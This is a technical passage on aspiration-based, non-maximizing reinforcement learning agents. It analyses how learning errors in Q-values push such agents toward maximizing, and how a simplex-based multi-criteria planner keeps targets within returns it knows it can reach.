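Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number, the Q-value, for each action in each state. After every step it moves this number part of the way towards a target: the reward it just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. Dumas's agent keeps three numbers. The first, Q, is the return it expects if it takes the action and then carries on in its usual way. The other two cover what would happen if it departed from its usual way for a single step:

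Q↑(s, a) = expected value of ( r + the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ )

Q↓(s, a) = expected value of ( r + the smallest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ )

So Q↑ can be lower than the Q⁺ in the shopping trip example, which was calculated as if the agent maximizes until the episode ends. Even if the agent learned all three functions perfectly, the range from Q↓ to Q↑ would only be an inner approximation of the feasible set, because it depends on the agent's current policy. The agent has to learn Q↑ and Q↓ separately, because calculating them from Q would require the probabilities of the next states, which it doesn't know.

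With a small probability, the agent takes a random action to explore. Otherwise it compares its aspiration with the Q-values of the available actions. Dumas's code distinguishes four cases.

| Q-values compared with the aspiration | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| One of them equals the aspiration | Takes that action |
| Some are higher and some are lower | Randomizes between the closest action on each side, so that their Q-values average to the aspiration |
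| All are higher | Takes the action with the lowest Q-value |
| All are lower | Takes the action with the highest Q-value |

The last two rows give the fallback rule. The Q-values assume that the agent will keep behaving as it does now, so the agent can start maximizing even when changing its later behavior would have been enough to reach the aspiration.

After the action, the agent applies the rescaling rule, but it calculates λ from Q instead of from its aspiration:

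λ = ( Q(s, a) − Q↓(s, a) ) / ( Q↑(s, a) − Q↓(s, a) )

ℵ(s′) = smallest Q(s′, a′) + λ · ( largest Q(s′, a′) − smallest Q(s′, a′) )

The agent then updates all three functions. The target for Q is the reward plus the new aspiration, so the aspiration affects the agent's later estimates of the returns it can get. Another parameter, μ, smooths λ from step to step during learning to keep the agent from swinging between maximizing and minimizing.

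### Three small environments

Dumas tested versions of the agent that use neural networks instead of tables. The first environment is an iterated bandit, in which the agent chooses between several slot-machine arms for a fixed number of rounds. Each arm gives a fixed reward plus random noise, and the agent observes only the round number. The second is a grid version of the boat race, with a reward of 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and −1 for any other move. The third is an empty room in which the agent must find the exit. It gets a reward only when it reaches the exit, and the reward shrinks with the number of steps it took.

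Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy in each environment has a return of 1. Most results are averages over 10 training runs, with 100 evaluations of each trained agent. To measure how well an algorithm meets its aspirations, Dumas trained it on several of them and calculated

error = square root of the average of ( achieved return − aspiration )²

which is 0 for an agent that is right on average for every aspiration.

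As a first test, Dumas trained agents that keep the same λ in all states. In the bandit, the return rose linearly with λ, as theory predicts when actions affect the reward but not the next state. In the boat race, the relationship looked quadratic. The empty room gave a similar but noisier curve, which dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should simply maximize. The ordinary maximizing algorithm was also unstable in the empty room, so aspirations can't explain all the poor results there.

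### A low estimate that confirms itself

The full algorithm did worse than the simple subtraction rule. In the bandit, Dumas traced the problem to Q-values that were too low, which made the agent underestimate what was feasible. As random exploration faded out during training, the agent got stuck with a strategy that missed its target.

A smaller example shows how the agent can get stuck. It follows from the algorithm's equations but is not one of Dumas's. An agent aspires to a total of 1.8 over two rounds of a bandit whose two arms pay 0 and 1. It should pull the better arm in the first round, then pull it with probability 0.8 in the second. But suppose that early in training it pulls the better arm only 30 percent of the time in the second round. Its first-round estimates are then 0.3 and 1.3. Both are below 1.8, so it chooses the better arm. For this arm Q↓ is 1 and Q↑ is 2, so λ is 0.3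 and the new aspiration is 0.3. The agent therefore pulls the better arm 30 percent of the time in the second round again, and averages 1.3, as estimated.

The estimate of 1.3 correctly described the agent's own behavior, and further training would only confirm it, but the agent could have achieved 2. Under the rescaling rule, the harvester that thought 14 apples were out of reach picked at full speed all week. Dumas's agent instead maximizes for one step and then returns to its habit, because λ depends on Q and the unmet part of the aspiration is lost.

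Dumas corrected this by adding the unmet part back:

ℵ(s′) = rescaled aspiration + ( ℵ(s) − Q(s, a) )

In the two-round bandit this gives 0.3 + (1.8 − 1.3) = 0.8, which is correct. When the agent randomizes between two actions whose Q-values average to its aspiration, the added term is zero on average, so the correction changes nothing where rescaling already worked.

The correction also made the agents maximize early in training, whatever aspiration Dumas had given them. The corrected rule lowers the aspiration by what the agent expected the step to bring. While all Q-values are close to zero, the agent expects almost nothing from any step, so its aspiration hardly falls however much it collects. The aspiration stays above every estimate, and the fallback rule keeps choosing the action with the highest estimate until the Q-values have grown enough. In a simulation this wastes only training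 time, but an agent learning in a real orchard would strip the trees before it learned to stop.

### Subtraction against rescaling

To compare the two rules, Dumas introduced a parameter ρ that blends them. Without discounting, the blended rule is

ℵ(s′) = ℵ(s) − (1 − ρ) · reward received − ρ · reward expected

where the reward expected is Q(s, a) minus the rescaled aspiration. With ρ = 0 this is the subtraction rule, and with ρ = 1 it is the corrected rescaling rule. The harvester that wrote off half its shortfall used the same formula with ρ = 0.5.

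Dumas tried many combinations of ρ and μ, each with ten aspirations. A small ρ was crucial for a low error, while μ had no predictable effect. The agents did best when they tracked what they had received and made little use of what they had expected.

The comparison somewhat favors subtraction, though. The subtraction rule can miss the average when chance decides which state comes next. In the bandit, chance affects the payments but not the next state, and Dumas mentions no random moves in the two grid environments. Rescaling was therefore tested with poor estimates on tasks where its main advantage hardly mattered.

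Near the end of the internship, Dumas tried a version that first trains a lower and an upper agent, each with a fixed relative position, and then uses their values as the ends of the range. Because this training doesn't depend on the aspiration, the user can change the aspiration afterwards without retraining. This version also has a milder fallback rule. If the aspiration is above the range, the agent follows the upper policy, which doesn't maximize as long as its relative position is below 1.

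After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, the behavior of both agents had settled, but their Q-values were still too low. At that point, rescaling did worse than subtraction. By 1 million steps, rescaling had caught up, while the results for subtraction were unchanged. Since both policies had stopped changing long before, the improvement in rescaling must have come from more accurate Q-values.

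The new version performed poorly in the empty room. Dumas suggests, without having tested it, that this happened because the two agents learned from different parts of the room. The lower agent mostly stayed in the top left corner and the upper agent headed for the exit, so each had little experience of the states that an agent with an intermediate aspiration would visit. Dumas proposes training both on the states that the combined agent reaches.

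There may be two further reasons. The agent receives no reward until the episode ends, so the subtraction rule has nothing to subtract and can't correct errors along the way. The reward also depends on the number of steps taken, while the observation, as Dumas describes it, encodes only the tiles. An agent in front of the exit therefore gets the same observation whether leaving is worth 0.9 or 0.2. This doesn't matter for a maximizer, because leaving at once is best in either case. But an agent that aspires to 0.5 has to arrive after about 56 percent of the allowed steps, or randomize between arriving early and late.

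### Why the right order of actions is not enough

Q-learning usually works even when its values are inaccurate, because a maximizer uses only their order. In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) point out that adding the same amount to all Q-values changes neither the best action nor the exploration that depends on those values. Overestimation misleads a maximizer when it is greater for some actions than for others.

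An agent with an aspiration also needs its estimated returns to be the right size. Suppose it chooses once between two arms that pay 0.2 and 0.8, and it aspires to 0.5.

| Estimates for the two arms | Chance of pulling the better arm | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 (correct) | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 1.0 (both too high by 0.2) | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| 0.0 and 0.6 (both too low by 0.2) | 5/6 | 0.7 |
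| 0.1 and 0.4 (half the correct values) | 1 | 0.8 |

A maximizer would pull the better arm and earn 0.8 in every row. The aspiration-based agent misses its target by exactly the size of the shift, in the opposite direction. In the last row it maximizes, even though it ranks the arms correctly and has the right ratio between their values.

In a task with several steps, the subtraction rule can make up for such errors later, but the rescaling rule can't. An error that changes all estimates in the same proportion doesn't disrupt rescaling, though, because it cancels out in the formula for λ. If all Q-values were half their correct size in every state, the agent would misplace its aspiration only once, at the start, and then carry the relative position forward correctly.

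Training rarely produces such uniform errors, because the three functions change at different speeds. Suppose an action's correct values are Q↓ = 2, Q = 5 and Q↑ = 8, so λ is 1/2. If only Q lags and is still at 3.5, λ falls to 1/4 and the agent will aim too low in the next state. If only Q↑ lags and is still at 6, λ rises to 3/4 and the agent will aim too high. The wrong aspiration then enters the next target for Q, so one function's error spreads to the others. Training the two ends separately avoids this feedback, which probably explains part of the later version's success.

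### Too narrow at first, too wide later

Dumas's agents underestimated their returns, although Q-learning is better known for overestimating them. Both errors have understandable causes, and the same agent can make both at different times.

The underestimates come from the starting values. In the version with tables, Dumas sets the initial Q-values to zero, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as typical of Double Q-learning as well. Information about later rewards then has to travel back through the states one step at a time. In a corridor of ten steps, each with a reward of 1, the return from the entrance is 10. If the agent replaces its old estimate at every step, it learns a value of 1 everywhere in the first episode, because the next state's estimate is still zero at each update. The value at the entrance rises to 2 in the second episode and reaches 10 only in the tenth. With a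 more usual learning rate, where each update closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate at the entrance is still only about 5 after 50 episodes. An agent that aspires to 8 would consider it out of reach throughout those episodes.

The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists slow reward propagation among the typical visible failures of learning methods of this kind. Slow propagation keeps both ends of the range close to the starting value. If all rewards are positive, the upper end is affected most. In the boat race, where a wrong move gives a reward of -1, a starting value of zero also makes the lower end too high. The range begins as a single point and widens with experience, so for much of training it is an inner approximation of the reachable range.

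The overestimates come from maximization bias. Suppose ten actions are all worth the same, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On average, the largest of the ten errors is 1.54σ and the smallest is −1.54σ. If the agent takes its largest and smallest estimates as the ends of its range, that range will be about 3.1σ wide on average, although the true width is 0.

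More data reduces the problem only slowly. For a similar example, Döring and colleagues prove that the overestimate is at least proportional to

σᵣ · √(log k) / √N

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the rewards, k the number of actions and N the number of times the agent has tried each of them. To halve the false width, the agent needs four times as much experience. The number of actions matters less, since a hundred equal actions produce a width of about 5σ, compared with 3.1σ for ten. But the errors can add up over time. If the agent faces ten such choices in a row, with new errors at each, and learns the returns from maximizing and minimizing all the way to the end, it will believe in a range 31σ wide.

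The harm depends on where the aspiration lies. If each of the ten actions is worth 5 and σ is 1, the agent believes it can get anything from about 3.5 to 6.5. If it aspires to 5, it chooses actions with estimates close to 5 and gets 5. If it aspires to 6, it chooses overestimated actions and still gets 5. At the top of the range, it chooses the most overestimated action and falls short by about 1.5.

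An agent that compensates for a shortfall is therefore likely to fall short again. It raises its aspiration and moves towards the actions whose values are most overestimated. Those return less than it expects, so it has to raise its aspiration further. The harvester overestimated every action by the same percentage. If the errors are instead largest for the actions with the highest estimated values, an agent would probably spend a larger share of the episode maximizing than the harvester's formula suggests. While an agent is still learning, each shortfall also corrects an estimate, but an agent with fixed values repeats the mistake in every episode.

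Why did Dumas see so little of this? The way the agents learn may be part of the answer. An agent with a fixed λ doesn't use the highest estimate in the next state as its target. It uses a point between the lowest and the highest. In the example with ten equal actions, the systematic error of that target is

(2λ − 1) · 1.54σ

At λ = 1/2 the two errors cancel, and at λ = 0.8 the overestimate is 0.92σ, compared with 1.54σ for a maximizer. Because noise inflates these agents' values less, the low starting values can dominate for longer. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the underestimates that remained after 100,000 steps.

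### Correcting both ends

Most methods against overestimation were built for maximizers, which use only the upper end of the range. Double Q-learning picks the action that looks best in one set of estimates and takes its value from a second set. If the action looked best only because its first estimate was too high by chance, the second estimate is no more likely than usual to be too high. The "clipped" variant uses the lower of the two estimates for that action.

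The table shows what these methods would do to a range with two ends, calculated for the ten equal actions. The values are averages in units of σ and assume that the errors of the two sets are independent. The correct value is 0 everywhere.

| Method | Upper end | Lower end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of estimates | 1.54 | −1.54 | 3.08 |
| Double estimates at both ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower of two values at both ends | −0.05 | −1.59 | 1.54 |
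| Lower value at the top, higher value at the bottom | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

Clipping repairs the upper end almost perfectly. At the lower end, where the estimate is already too low, it makes the error slightly larger. Half the excess width remains, all of it below the true value. An agent with this range would treat returns as reachable that are much lower than any it can really get, and if told to aim for one, it would end up above its target. A designer who wants to use clipping has to reverse it at the lower end and take the higher of the two values.

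In the last row, reversed clipping puts the lower end above the upper end on average, and then a relative position between them makes no sense. Double estimates are right on average but can also cross, and with ten equal actions they do so half the time. An agent that uses either method needs a rule for crossed ends. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* sets the relative position in an interval of zero width to 1/2 by convention, which would be a natural choice here too.

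Ten equal actions are also an extreme case. If the actions differ in value, the first set will sometimes choose an inferior one. The second set then gives that action's ordinary value, so double estimates tend to put the upper end too low and, by the same logic, the lower end too high. Döring and colleagues warn that Double Q-learning sometimes underestimates severely. But *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reports that in a standard textbook example it kept a small overestimate even after converging. A designer therefore can't rely on knowing the direction of the remaining error, which an error margin would require.

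With neural networks, the two sets are never fully independent. The method of Nagarajan and colleagues, which makes them less correlated, outscored Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. But a game score mainly reflects how well the agent ranks its actions, not how closely the learned values match the returns at both ends of the range.

Averaging seems better suited to a range because it treats both ends alike. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews *Averaged Q-learning*, which takes the mean of several value functions before finding the maximum. This reduces the noise and therefore the errors at both ends. Maxmin Q-learning, a related method, uses the minimum of several functions instead and would need the same reversal as clipping.

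Döring and colleagues adapt the correction to each state. In their example, the agent first chooses between two sides, each leading to a set of noisy actions. With the same settings, ordinary Q-learning can fail because it overestimates one side, and Double Q-learning can fail because it underestimates the other. Their method learns the whole distribution of returns for each action and gives the double estimate more weight when that distribution is wide compared with those of the other actions. An aspiration-based agent could use the same information to decide how much to trust each end of its range.

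None of these methods speeds up the flow of information from later states. Clipping would have made Dumas's agents perform worse, because it lowers an upper end that was already too low. Low estimates can be useful when an agent has to stay within a safety limit, but here they trigger the fallback rule. A better remedy for early training might be to start with the upper end above every possible return and the lower end below. The range would then shrink towards the true one, and the agent would begin with moderate actions instead of extreme ones. This requires separate functions for the two ends, which only the later version of Dumas's algorithm has. The agent would also accept aspirations that it can't meet for part of its training.

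### Experiments since 2023

The researchers who continued the work mostly avoided the problem. According to *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary of the project, they soon had more trouble with the learning algorithms than with the policies they wanted to study. After discussions with other researchers, Heitzig switched to agents that plan with a given model of the world, which worked much better. These agents calculate their range from the model, so they have no low starting values to overcome. Their guarantee holds only if the model is correct, so learning an accurate range now depends on learning an accurate model instead of accurate value functions.

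Dima and colleagues returned briefly to learning in 2024, suggesting that an agent could learn the values of its reference policies with a method such as expected SARSA. They state that preliminary experiments with a single metric support this, but they give no data, so we can't tell how accurate the learned values were or how much training they needed. The suggestion makes sense given the errors above, because expected SARSA learns the value of a given policy by averaging over the actions that the policy would take, so it doesn't pick out the highest of several noisy estimates. But the agent still has to find suitable reference policies first, and it still starts from arbitrary values that take time to correct.

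SatisfIA still lists learning algorithms among its aims, but its project page reports no new experiments with them. Other work called satisficing tends to have a different purpose. *Sat-EnQ* (2025), for instance, trains agents to first learn stable, conservative values and then optimize fully. This method is meant to produce better maximizers, and it doesn't test whether an agent can hit a target in the middle of its range.

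Nobody seems to have published a replication of Dumas's comparison between subtraction and rescaling, so the finding that rescaling catches up after 1 million steps rests on two small environments, neither of which has the random transitions that rescaling was designed for. Nor has anyone reported results for aspiration-based agents with double or averaged estimates, or with starting values outside the feasible range. All of these experiments would need little compute by current standards. They would be most informative if they also compared the learned ends of the range with the true ones, which is easy in a small environment. This comparison would show directly when an agent maximizes because its learned range is wrong.

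## A multi-criteria planner that stays inside returns it knows it can reach

To judge which returns they could reach, Dumas's agents relied on values that were still changing. The planner that Dima and colleagues published in 2024 and corrected in 2025 is more cautious. It uses a model of the world to calculate what a few policies would return, and counts a return as reachable only if mixing those policies can produce it. Its range is therefore an inner approximation of the feasible set. If the model is correct, the planner never accepts a target it can't meet, but it may reject one it could have met.

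### Triangles in place of feasible sets

With d metrics, the planner uses d + 1 deterministic reference policies. Their expected returns form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Dima and colleagues call it the reference simplex.

Suppose a shopper passes two market stalls (this example is not from the paper). One sells apples and the other sells oranges, both in boxes of six, and the shopper buys at most one box at each. Written as (apples, oranges), the possible purchases are (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 6) and (6, 6), so the feasible set is a square with these corners. If the reference policies are to buy nothing, only apples or only oranges, their results are the corners of a triangle, which is the half of the square with at most six pieces of fruit in total.

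Every point in a triangle can be written as a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. For 2 apples and 1 orange, the weights are 1/2 for buying nothing, 1/3 for buying only apples and 1/6 for buying only oranges. The shopper could get the right average by picking one of the three policies at random with these probabilities at the start. But Dima and colleagues want it to choose its actions more freely, so the shopper decides one step at a time and needs a simplex for each step.

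Write vᵢ(s) for the expected return of reference policy i from state s, and qᵢ(s, a) for its expected return after action a. The simplices with these corners are R(s) and R(s, a). Two inclusions connect them:

R(s) ⊆ the set of all weighted averages of the R(s, a) over the available actions

R(s, a) ⊆ expected value of ( r + R(s′) )

The first inclusion means that an agent whose aspiration lies in R(s) can always find suitable actions. If the aspiration has weights wᵢ, the agent can take the action of policy i with probability wᵢ and aim for that policy's return. This may not be the best choice, but it proves that a suitable one exists.

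The second inclusion does the same for chance events. After action a, the agent keeps the weights and applies them to the corners of whichever state comes next:

aspiration after action a = Σ wᵢ · qᵢ(s, a)

aspiration in s′ = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(s′)

Each qᵢ(s, a) is the expected value of r + vᵢ(s′), so the reward plus the new aspiration averages exactly to the old aspiration. With one metric, the two weights are λ and 1 − λ, which gives the rescaling rule.

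An aspiration that starts inside a simplex can therefore stay inside one until the episode ends. Not every inner approximation has this property. If a planner picked a reachable triangle for each state separately, it could accept an aspiration that the next states' triangles don't support. The reference simplices avoid this problem because the same policies define all of them.

### A shopping list the planner would wrongly refuse

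Suppose the shopper is told to bring home 5 apples and 3 oranges on average. The shopper can do this, for example, by buying apples with probability 5/6 and oranges with probability 1/2. But the target totals eight pieces of fruit, and the triangle only includes totals up to six. A planner that treated the triangle as the whole feasible set would declare the target infeasible. If it then fell back to the nearest point in the triangle, it would aim for 4 apples and 2 oranges on average.

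The planner calculated all three corners correctly, so it needs different reference policies rather than more accurate values. If it replaces "buy nothing" with "buy both", the triangle covers the other half of the square and contains the target. The weights are then 1/2 for only apples, 1/6 for only oranges and 1/3 for both.

Every feasible target can be reached by mixing some set of d + 1 non-random reference policies, as in Main and Randour's result. A target outside the current triangle may therefore still be feasible.

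In this example, the planner could even reach the target without new policies. The reference policies return between (6, 0) and (6, 6) after buying apples, and between (0, 0) and (0, 6) after not buying them. Averages of these two sets fill the entire square, so the right-hand side of the first inclusion is larger than the triangle on the left, and everything in it is reachable. A planner that looked one step ahead before rejecting the target would buy apples with probability 5/6 and then aim for 3 oranges in either case. Looking ahead like this would be an easy improvement to the published algorithm, which tests only the starting state's simplex.

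### Searching for better reference policies

Dima and colleagues search for reference policies around a target point x. They choose a direction and work backwards from the last step to build a policy whose return lies roughly in that direction from x. For the next policy, they average the directions from all returns found so far towards x, so the search tends to look on the far side of x from those returns. It stops when the returns of d + 1 policies enclose x.

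For the target of 5 apples and 3 oranges, suppose the search starts towards fewer of both fruits. This gives the policy that buys nothing. The second direction runs from (0, 0) through the target and gives the policy that buys both fruits. The third points towards more apples and fewer oranges and gives the policy that buys only apples. The returns of these three policies enclose the target, so the search ends after three attempts, the fewest possible.

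Nobody has proved how many attempts the search needs in general. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the average number grows in proportion to d. The average would be exactly 2d + 1 if the returns lay in uniformly random directions around x. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, in random environments with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. The average stayed below 2d + 1 in every case.

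However, these tests used an easy target of 5 in every metric. The rewards were uniformly random between 0 and 1, so an agent acting at random over ten steps would also average about 5. The target therefore lay near the middle of the feasible set, with policies on all sides. When a target is close to the edge, few policies lie beyond it, so the search may take much longer to enclose it. A planner that gives up after a fixed number of attempts will probably make most of its wrong refusals on such targets.

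The search also has to start from a feasible point. Dima and colleagues suggest finding one by binary search but don't go into detail, so the planner needs some other way to tell feasible targets from infeasible ones.

Alternatively, the planner could modify the policies it already has. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that neighboring corners of the feasible set almost always belong to policies that differ in just one state. For example, "buy only apples" and "buy both" differ only at the orange stall. A planner whose triangle just misses the target could try such single-state changes first. The paper's algorithm follows only the Pareto front, the part of the boundary where no metric can rise without another falling. An aspiration-based planner would have to explore the rest of the boundary too, because it doesn't necessarily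 aim to increase its metrics.

### How much a simplex leaves out

The shopper's triangle covers half of the feasible set, and no triangle in a square can cover more. In other convex shapes, the largest triangle can cover a smaller share of the area. Blaschke proved in 1923 that this share is smallest for a disc (recounted in Lángi and Wang, 2025, *Variants of a Theorem of Macbeath in Finite Dimensional Normed Spaces*). Macbeath extended this result to balls in any number of dimensions in 1957. The shares below follow from the formulas for regular simplices and balls.

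| Number of metrics | Share of a ball that the largest simplex covers |
|---|---|
| 2 (disc) | 41% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.003% |

These are worst cases for the best possible simplex. The planner doesn't look for the largest one, so its own may cover less.

The simplex only has to contain the chosen aspiration, or overlap with it if the aspiration is a set. Since the planner builds the simplex around its target, even a tiny one can be enough. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of whether the agent can meet its aspiration, but a small simplex can still restrict how the agent does so.

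Suppose the shopper is still at home and can either go to the market or order a delivery of one box of each fruit. The first reference policy orders the delivery, the second goes to the market for apples only, and the third goes for oranges only. Their triangle contains the target of 5 apples and 3 oranges. Each policy must also specify what to do in states it never visits. Suppose the first would buy nothing at the market. The triangle for going to the market is then the original one, where the total is at most six pieces of fruit.

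The planner can't give the market trip an aspiration of (5, 3), because that lies outside this triangle. It assigns the trip a smaller purchase and makes up the difference with deliveries. Within the triangle, the trip brings at most six pieces. A delivery brings twelve and the target is eight, so the agent has to order a delivery at least one time in three. In reality it could go to the market every time. If deliveries had a harmful side effect, the agent would cause it needlessly, because the simplex for the safer action is too small.

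Dima and colleagues' search makes this waste less likely because it aims a policy in the same direction in every state. A policy that aims for more of both fruits would normally buy both at the market too. But the two inclusions hold either way, so they don't protect against the waste.

### Shrinking aspirations

An aspiration can also be a set, such as "4 to 6 apples and 2 to 4 oranges". A set gives the agent more freedom, but it is harder to carry over to the next state. If the agent mapped each point in the set by keeping its weights, the resulting sets could have different shapes in different next states. With two or more metrics, the average of these sets can extend beyond the original set, so the agent could miss its aspiration.

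Dima and colleagues therefore map only the center and place a copy of the set around it. If the copy doesn't fit into the next simplex, they shrink it until it does. They also describe a variant that cuts off the parts that stick out instead of shrinking the copy. This keeps more of the set, but the set can gain up to d + 1 new faces at each step, which they expect to make the variant slower.

The planner also shrinks aspirations when it chooses an action. It first freely picks any available action, perhaps because it seems safest. It then picks counteracting actions, one towards each corner of the simplex, and fits a copy of the aspiration into each action's simplex. Finally, it sets the probabilities to make the freely chosen action as likely as possible while keeping the average inside the aspiration.

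In a one-metric example of the tradeoff, the aspiration is 4 to 6. The freely chosen action can return 6 to 9, and the counteracting action can return 0 to 3.

| Width of the actions' aspirations | Aspiration after the free action | Aspiration after the counteracting action | Highest probability of the free action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no shrinking) | 6 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 2 to 3 | 75% |
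| 0 | exactly 6 | exactly 3 | 100% |

Shrinking gives the agent more freedom in choosing its current action but less freedom afterwards. In the last row, it can always take the action it prefers, but it must then get a return of exactly 6. That is the lowest return possible after that action, so the agent has to minimize its return for the rest of the episode. Without shrinking, it takes its preferred action less often but can then aim for any return between 6 and 8.

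To spread the loss, Dima and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the size of the copy relative to the original. With T steps remaining and d metrics, each side may keep at most this fraction of its length:

( 1 − 1/T )^(1/d)

The volume of the aspiration set then falls by equal amounts at each step and reaches zero at the end. In a ten-step episode, half the volume is left after five steps. Less may be left despite the limit, because a small simplex may force the agent to shrink the set further.

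Shrinking also affects satisficers. Suppose the shopper from the first example can only take public transport, so its interval runs from 2 to 4 before the trip and from 3 to 6 at the market. A satisficer that wants at least 3 apples has an aspiration of 3 to 4, which includes the maximum. The aspiration's center, 3.5, is three quarters of the way up the first interval, so its center at the market is 5.25. The copy around that center is still 1 wide and runs from 4.75 to 5.75.

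The new aspiration excludes 6, the maximum at the market. The agent started as a satisficer that would have accepted buying two packs every time, but now it has to buy a single pack on some trips. Dima and colleagues note that this happens when the next state's interval is wider than the action's, as it is here (3 versus 2). If the shopper walked to the market instead, both intervals would run from 3 to 6, and a satisficer could keep the maximum in its aspiration. But the size limit would still remove the maximum, because it shrinks the aspiration set around its center even when nothing else does.

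So the planner can remove Armstrong's problem of the missing upper limit as a side effect of its bookkeeping, but this depends on the variant. With one metric, the planner can instead map both ends of the aspiration by their relative positions, which turns 3 to 4 into 4.5 to 6 at the market and leaves the maximum acceptable.

### When the corners are learned

Everything so far assumes that the planner knows the exact return of each reference policy. If an agent learns these returns instead, the corners will contain errors, and the simplex may no longer lie inside the feasible set.

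Suppose the reference policies are to buy nothing, only apples, or both, and the agent has wrongly learned that buying both brings 7 apples and 7 oranges, when it actually brings 6 of each. Its triangle now extends outside the square. It would accept a target of 6.5 apples and 6 oranges, although the stall never sells more than 6 apples per trip. It also misses feasible targets. For a target of 5 apples and 3 oranges, it would buy both with probability 3/7 and only apples with probability 1/3, and bring home an average of 4.57 apples and 2.57 oranges.

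The first inclusion is easier to preserve than the second when the agent learns its values. The agent can preserve the first by calculating each vᵢ(s) from the learned qᵢ(s, a) for the action that policy i takes. The second requires that qᵢ(s, a) equal the expected value of r + vᵢ(s′), which the agent can't check without knowing the probabilities of the next states. With learned values, this equality holds only approximately.

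The error in the average return is limited, at least for a single-point aspiration. Let δ be the largest difference between qᵢ(s, a) and the expected value of r + vᵢ(s′). Each step then shifts the expected return by at most δ, because the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Over an episode of T steps, the expected return misses the aspiration by at most Tδ. This bound covers only the average over all outcomes. The agent's behavior after a particular outcome can change far more, especially when a simplex is nearly flat.

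For example, suppose the shopper is equally likely to end up at either of two markets. The three reference policies have these expected returns, in apples and oranges.

| Reference policy | First market | Second market | Average before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 5.8) | (0, 2.9) |
| 2 | (6, 0) | (6, 5.8) | (6, 2.9) |
| 3 | (3, 6) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |

Both markets have large triangles, but the differences in oranges almost cancel out in the average. The triangle before the trip is 6 apples wide and only 0.1 oranges high.

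The aspiration is (3, 2.95), halfway up this triangle. With correct values, policy 3 has weight 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, so the shopper aims for 3 oranges at the first market and 2.9 at the second. If the agent has instead learned that policy 3 yields 2.95 oranges on average, rather than 3, the aspiration coincides with policy 3's corner and that policy gets all the weight. The shopper then aims for 6 oranges at the first market and none at the second.

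An error of 0.05 oranges changes the aspiration at the first market by 3, which is 60 times as much. The average over both markets is still only 0.05 too high, as the bound predicts. But if 6 is the most oranges the first market sells, the agent now maximizes there when it should have bought a moderate amount. An evaluation that checked only average returns would not detect this.

If the learned value were 2.93, the aspiration would lie just outside the triangle, and the planner would move it back inside before mapping it. Without that step, the formula would give policy 3 a weight of 5/3, and the resulting plan would have the shopper buy 10 oranges at the first market.

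Dima and colleagues assume that no simplex is completely flat, which holds almost surely if there are enough actions with enough different outcomes. Simplices can still be nearly flat, however. An agent with learned corners could compare the height of each simplex with the likely error of its corners, and look for other reference policies if the two are similar in size.

Another approach to learning avoids simplices. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) train an agent repeatedly on different weighted sums of the metrics, then mix the resulting policies so that the average return approaches a target set. Part of the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of training rounds, so halving that part takes four times as many rounds. Dima and colleagues expect their method to need far fewer rounds if their conjecture about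 the search is right. But this comparison counts only rounds, and each round of their method has to produce accurate corners. Accuracy within rounds also matters for Miryoosefi and colleagues, whose guarantee includes an error from imperfect training and estimation that additional rounds don't remove.

### Bounding the feasible set from both sides

A planner can use a simplex to show that a target is feasible, but never that it is infeasible. Suppose the shopper at the two stalls has a bag that holds only six pieces of fruit. Buying nothing, only apples or only oranges still gives the same triangle, and the target of 5 apples and 3 oranges still lies outside it, but this time the target is out of reach. The planner can't distinguish the two situations from the triangle alone.

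To find out, the planner can calculate the most fruit that any policy brings home. Without the bag, the answer is 12, from buying both boxes. This gives a new corner, and the target turns out to be feasible. With the bag, the answer is 6. Every feasible return then satisfies

apples + oranges ≤ 6

and the target, which adds up to 8, is impossible.

The planner can do the same with any weighted sum of the metrics. Maximizing the sum gives it a policy whose return is certainly reachable and a boundary (a line for two metrics, a plane for three) that no policy's return can cross. These returns are the corners of an inner approximation of the feasible set, and the boundaries form an outer approximation. The true set lies between the two, and the planner doesn't yet know whether the returns in the gap are reachable.

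Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, use this to test whether a system can meet several requirements at once. In their example, one event should happen with probability at least 0.2 and another with probability at least 0.7. Maximizing the sum of the two probabilities gives a policy that achieves 0.4 and 0.6, so no policy can achieve a sum above 1. The target's sum is 0.9, so the target may still be reachable. A second maximization, with more weight on the second event, finds a policy that achieves 0.1 and 0.9. Mixing the two policies meets both requirements. If the target were 0.4 and 0.7, its sum would be 1.1, and the first maximization would be enough to rule it out.

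In the worst case, the number of maximizations grows exponentially with the size of the model, but Forejt and colleagues report that it was usually small in practice. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) also uses such paired bounds, refining inner and outer approximations for models made up of smaller components.

These methods check whether a system can achieve at least certain values, so they only need to maximize. An aspiration also has to exclude returns that are too high, so the planner needs boundaries on all sides. *Approximations of unbounded convex projections and unbounded convex sets* (2023) offers a suitable starting point for bounded sets. Its method maximizes and minimizes each coordinate separately to get an outer box, then refines the box. For the shopper, the box runs from 0 to 6 for each fruit, with or without the bag. If the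 planner has found only the three original corners, half of the box is still in doubt, including the target of 5 and 3. Maximizing the total amount of fruit settles the question, with or without the bag.

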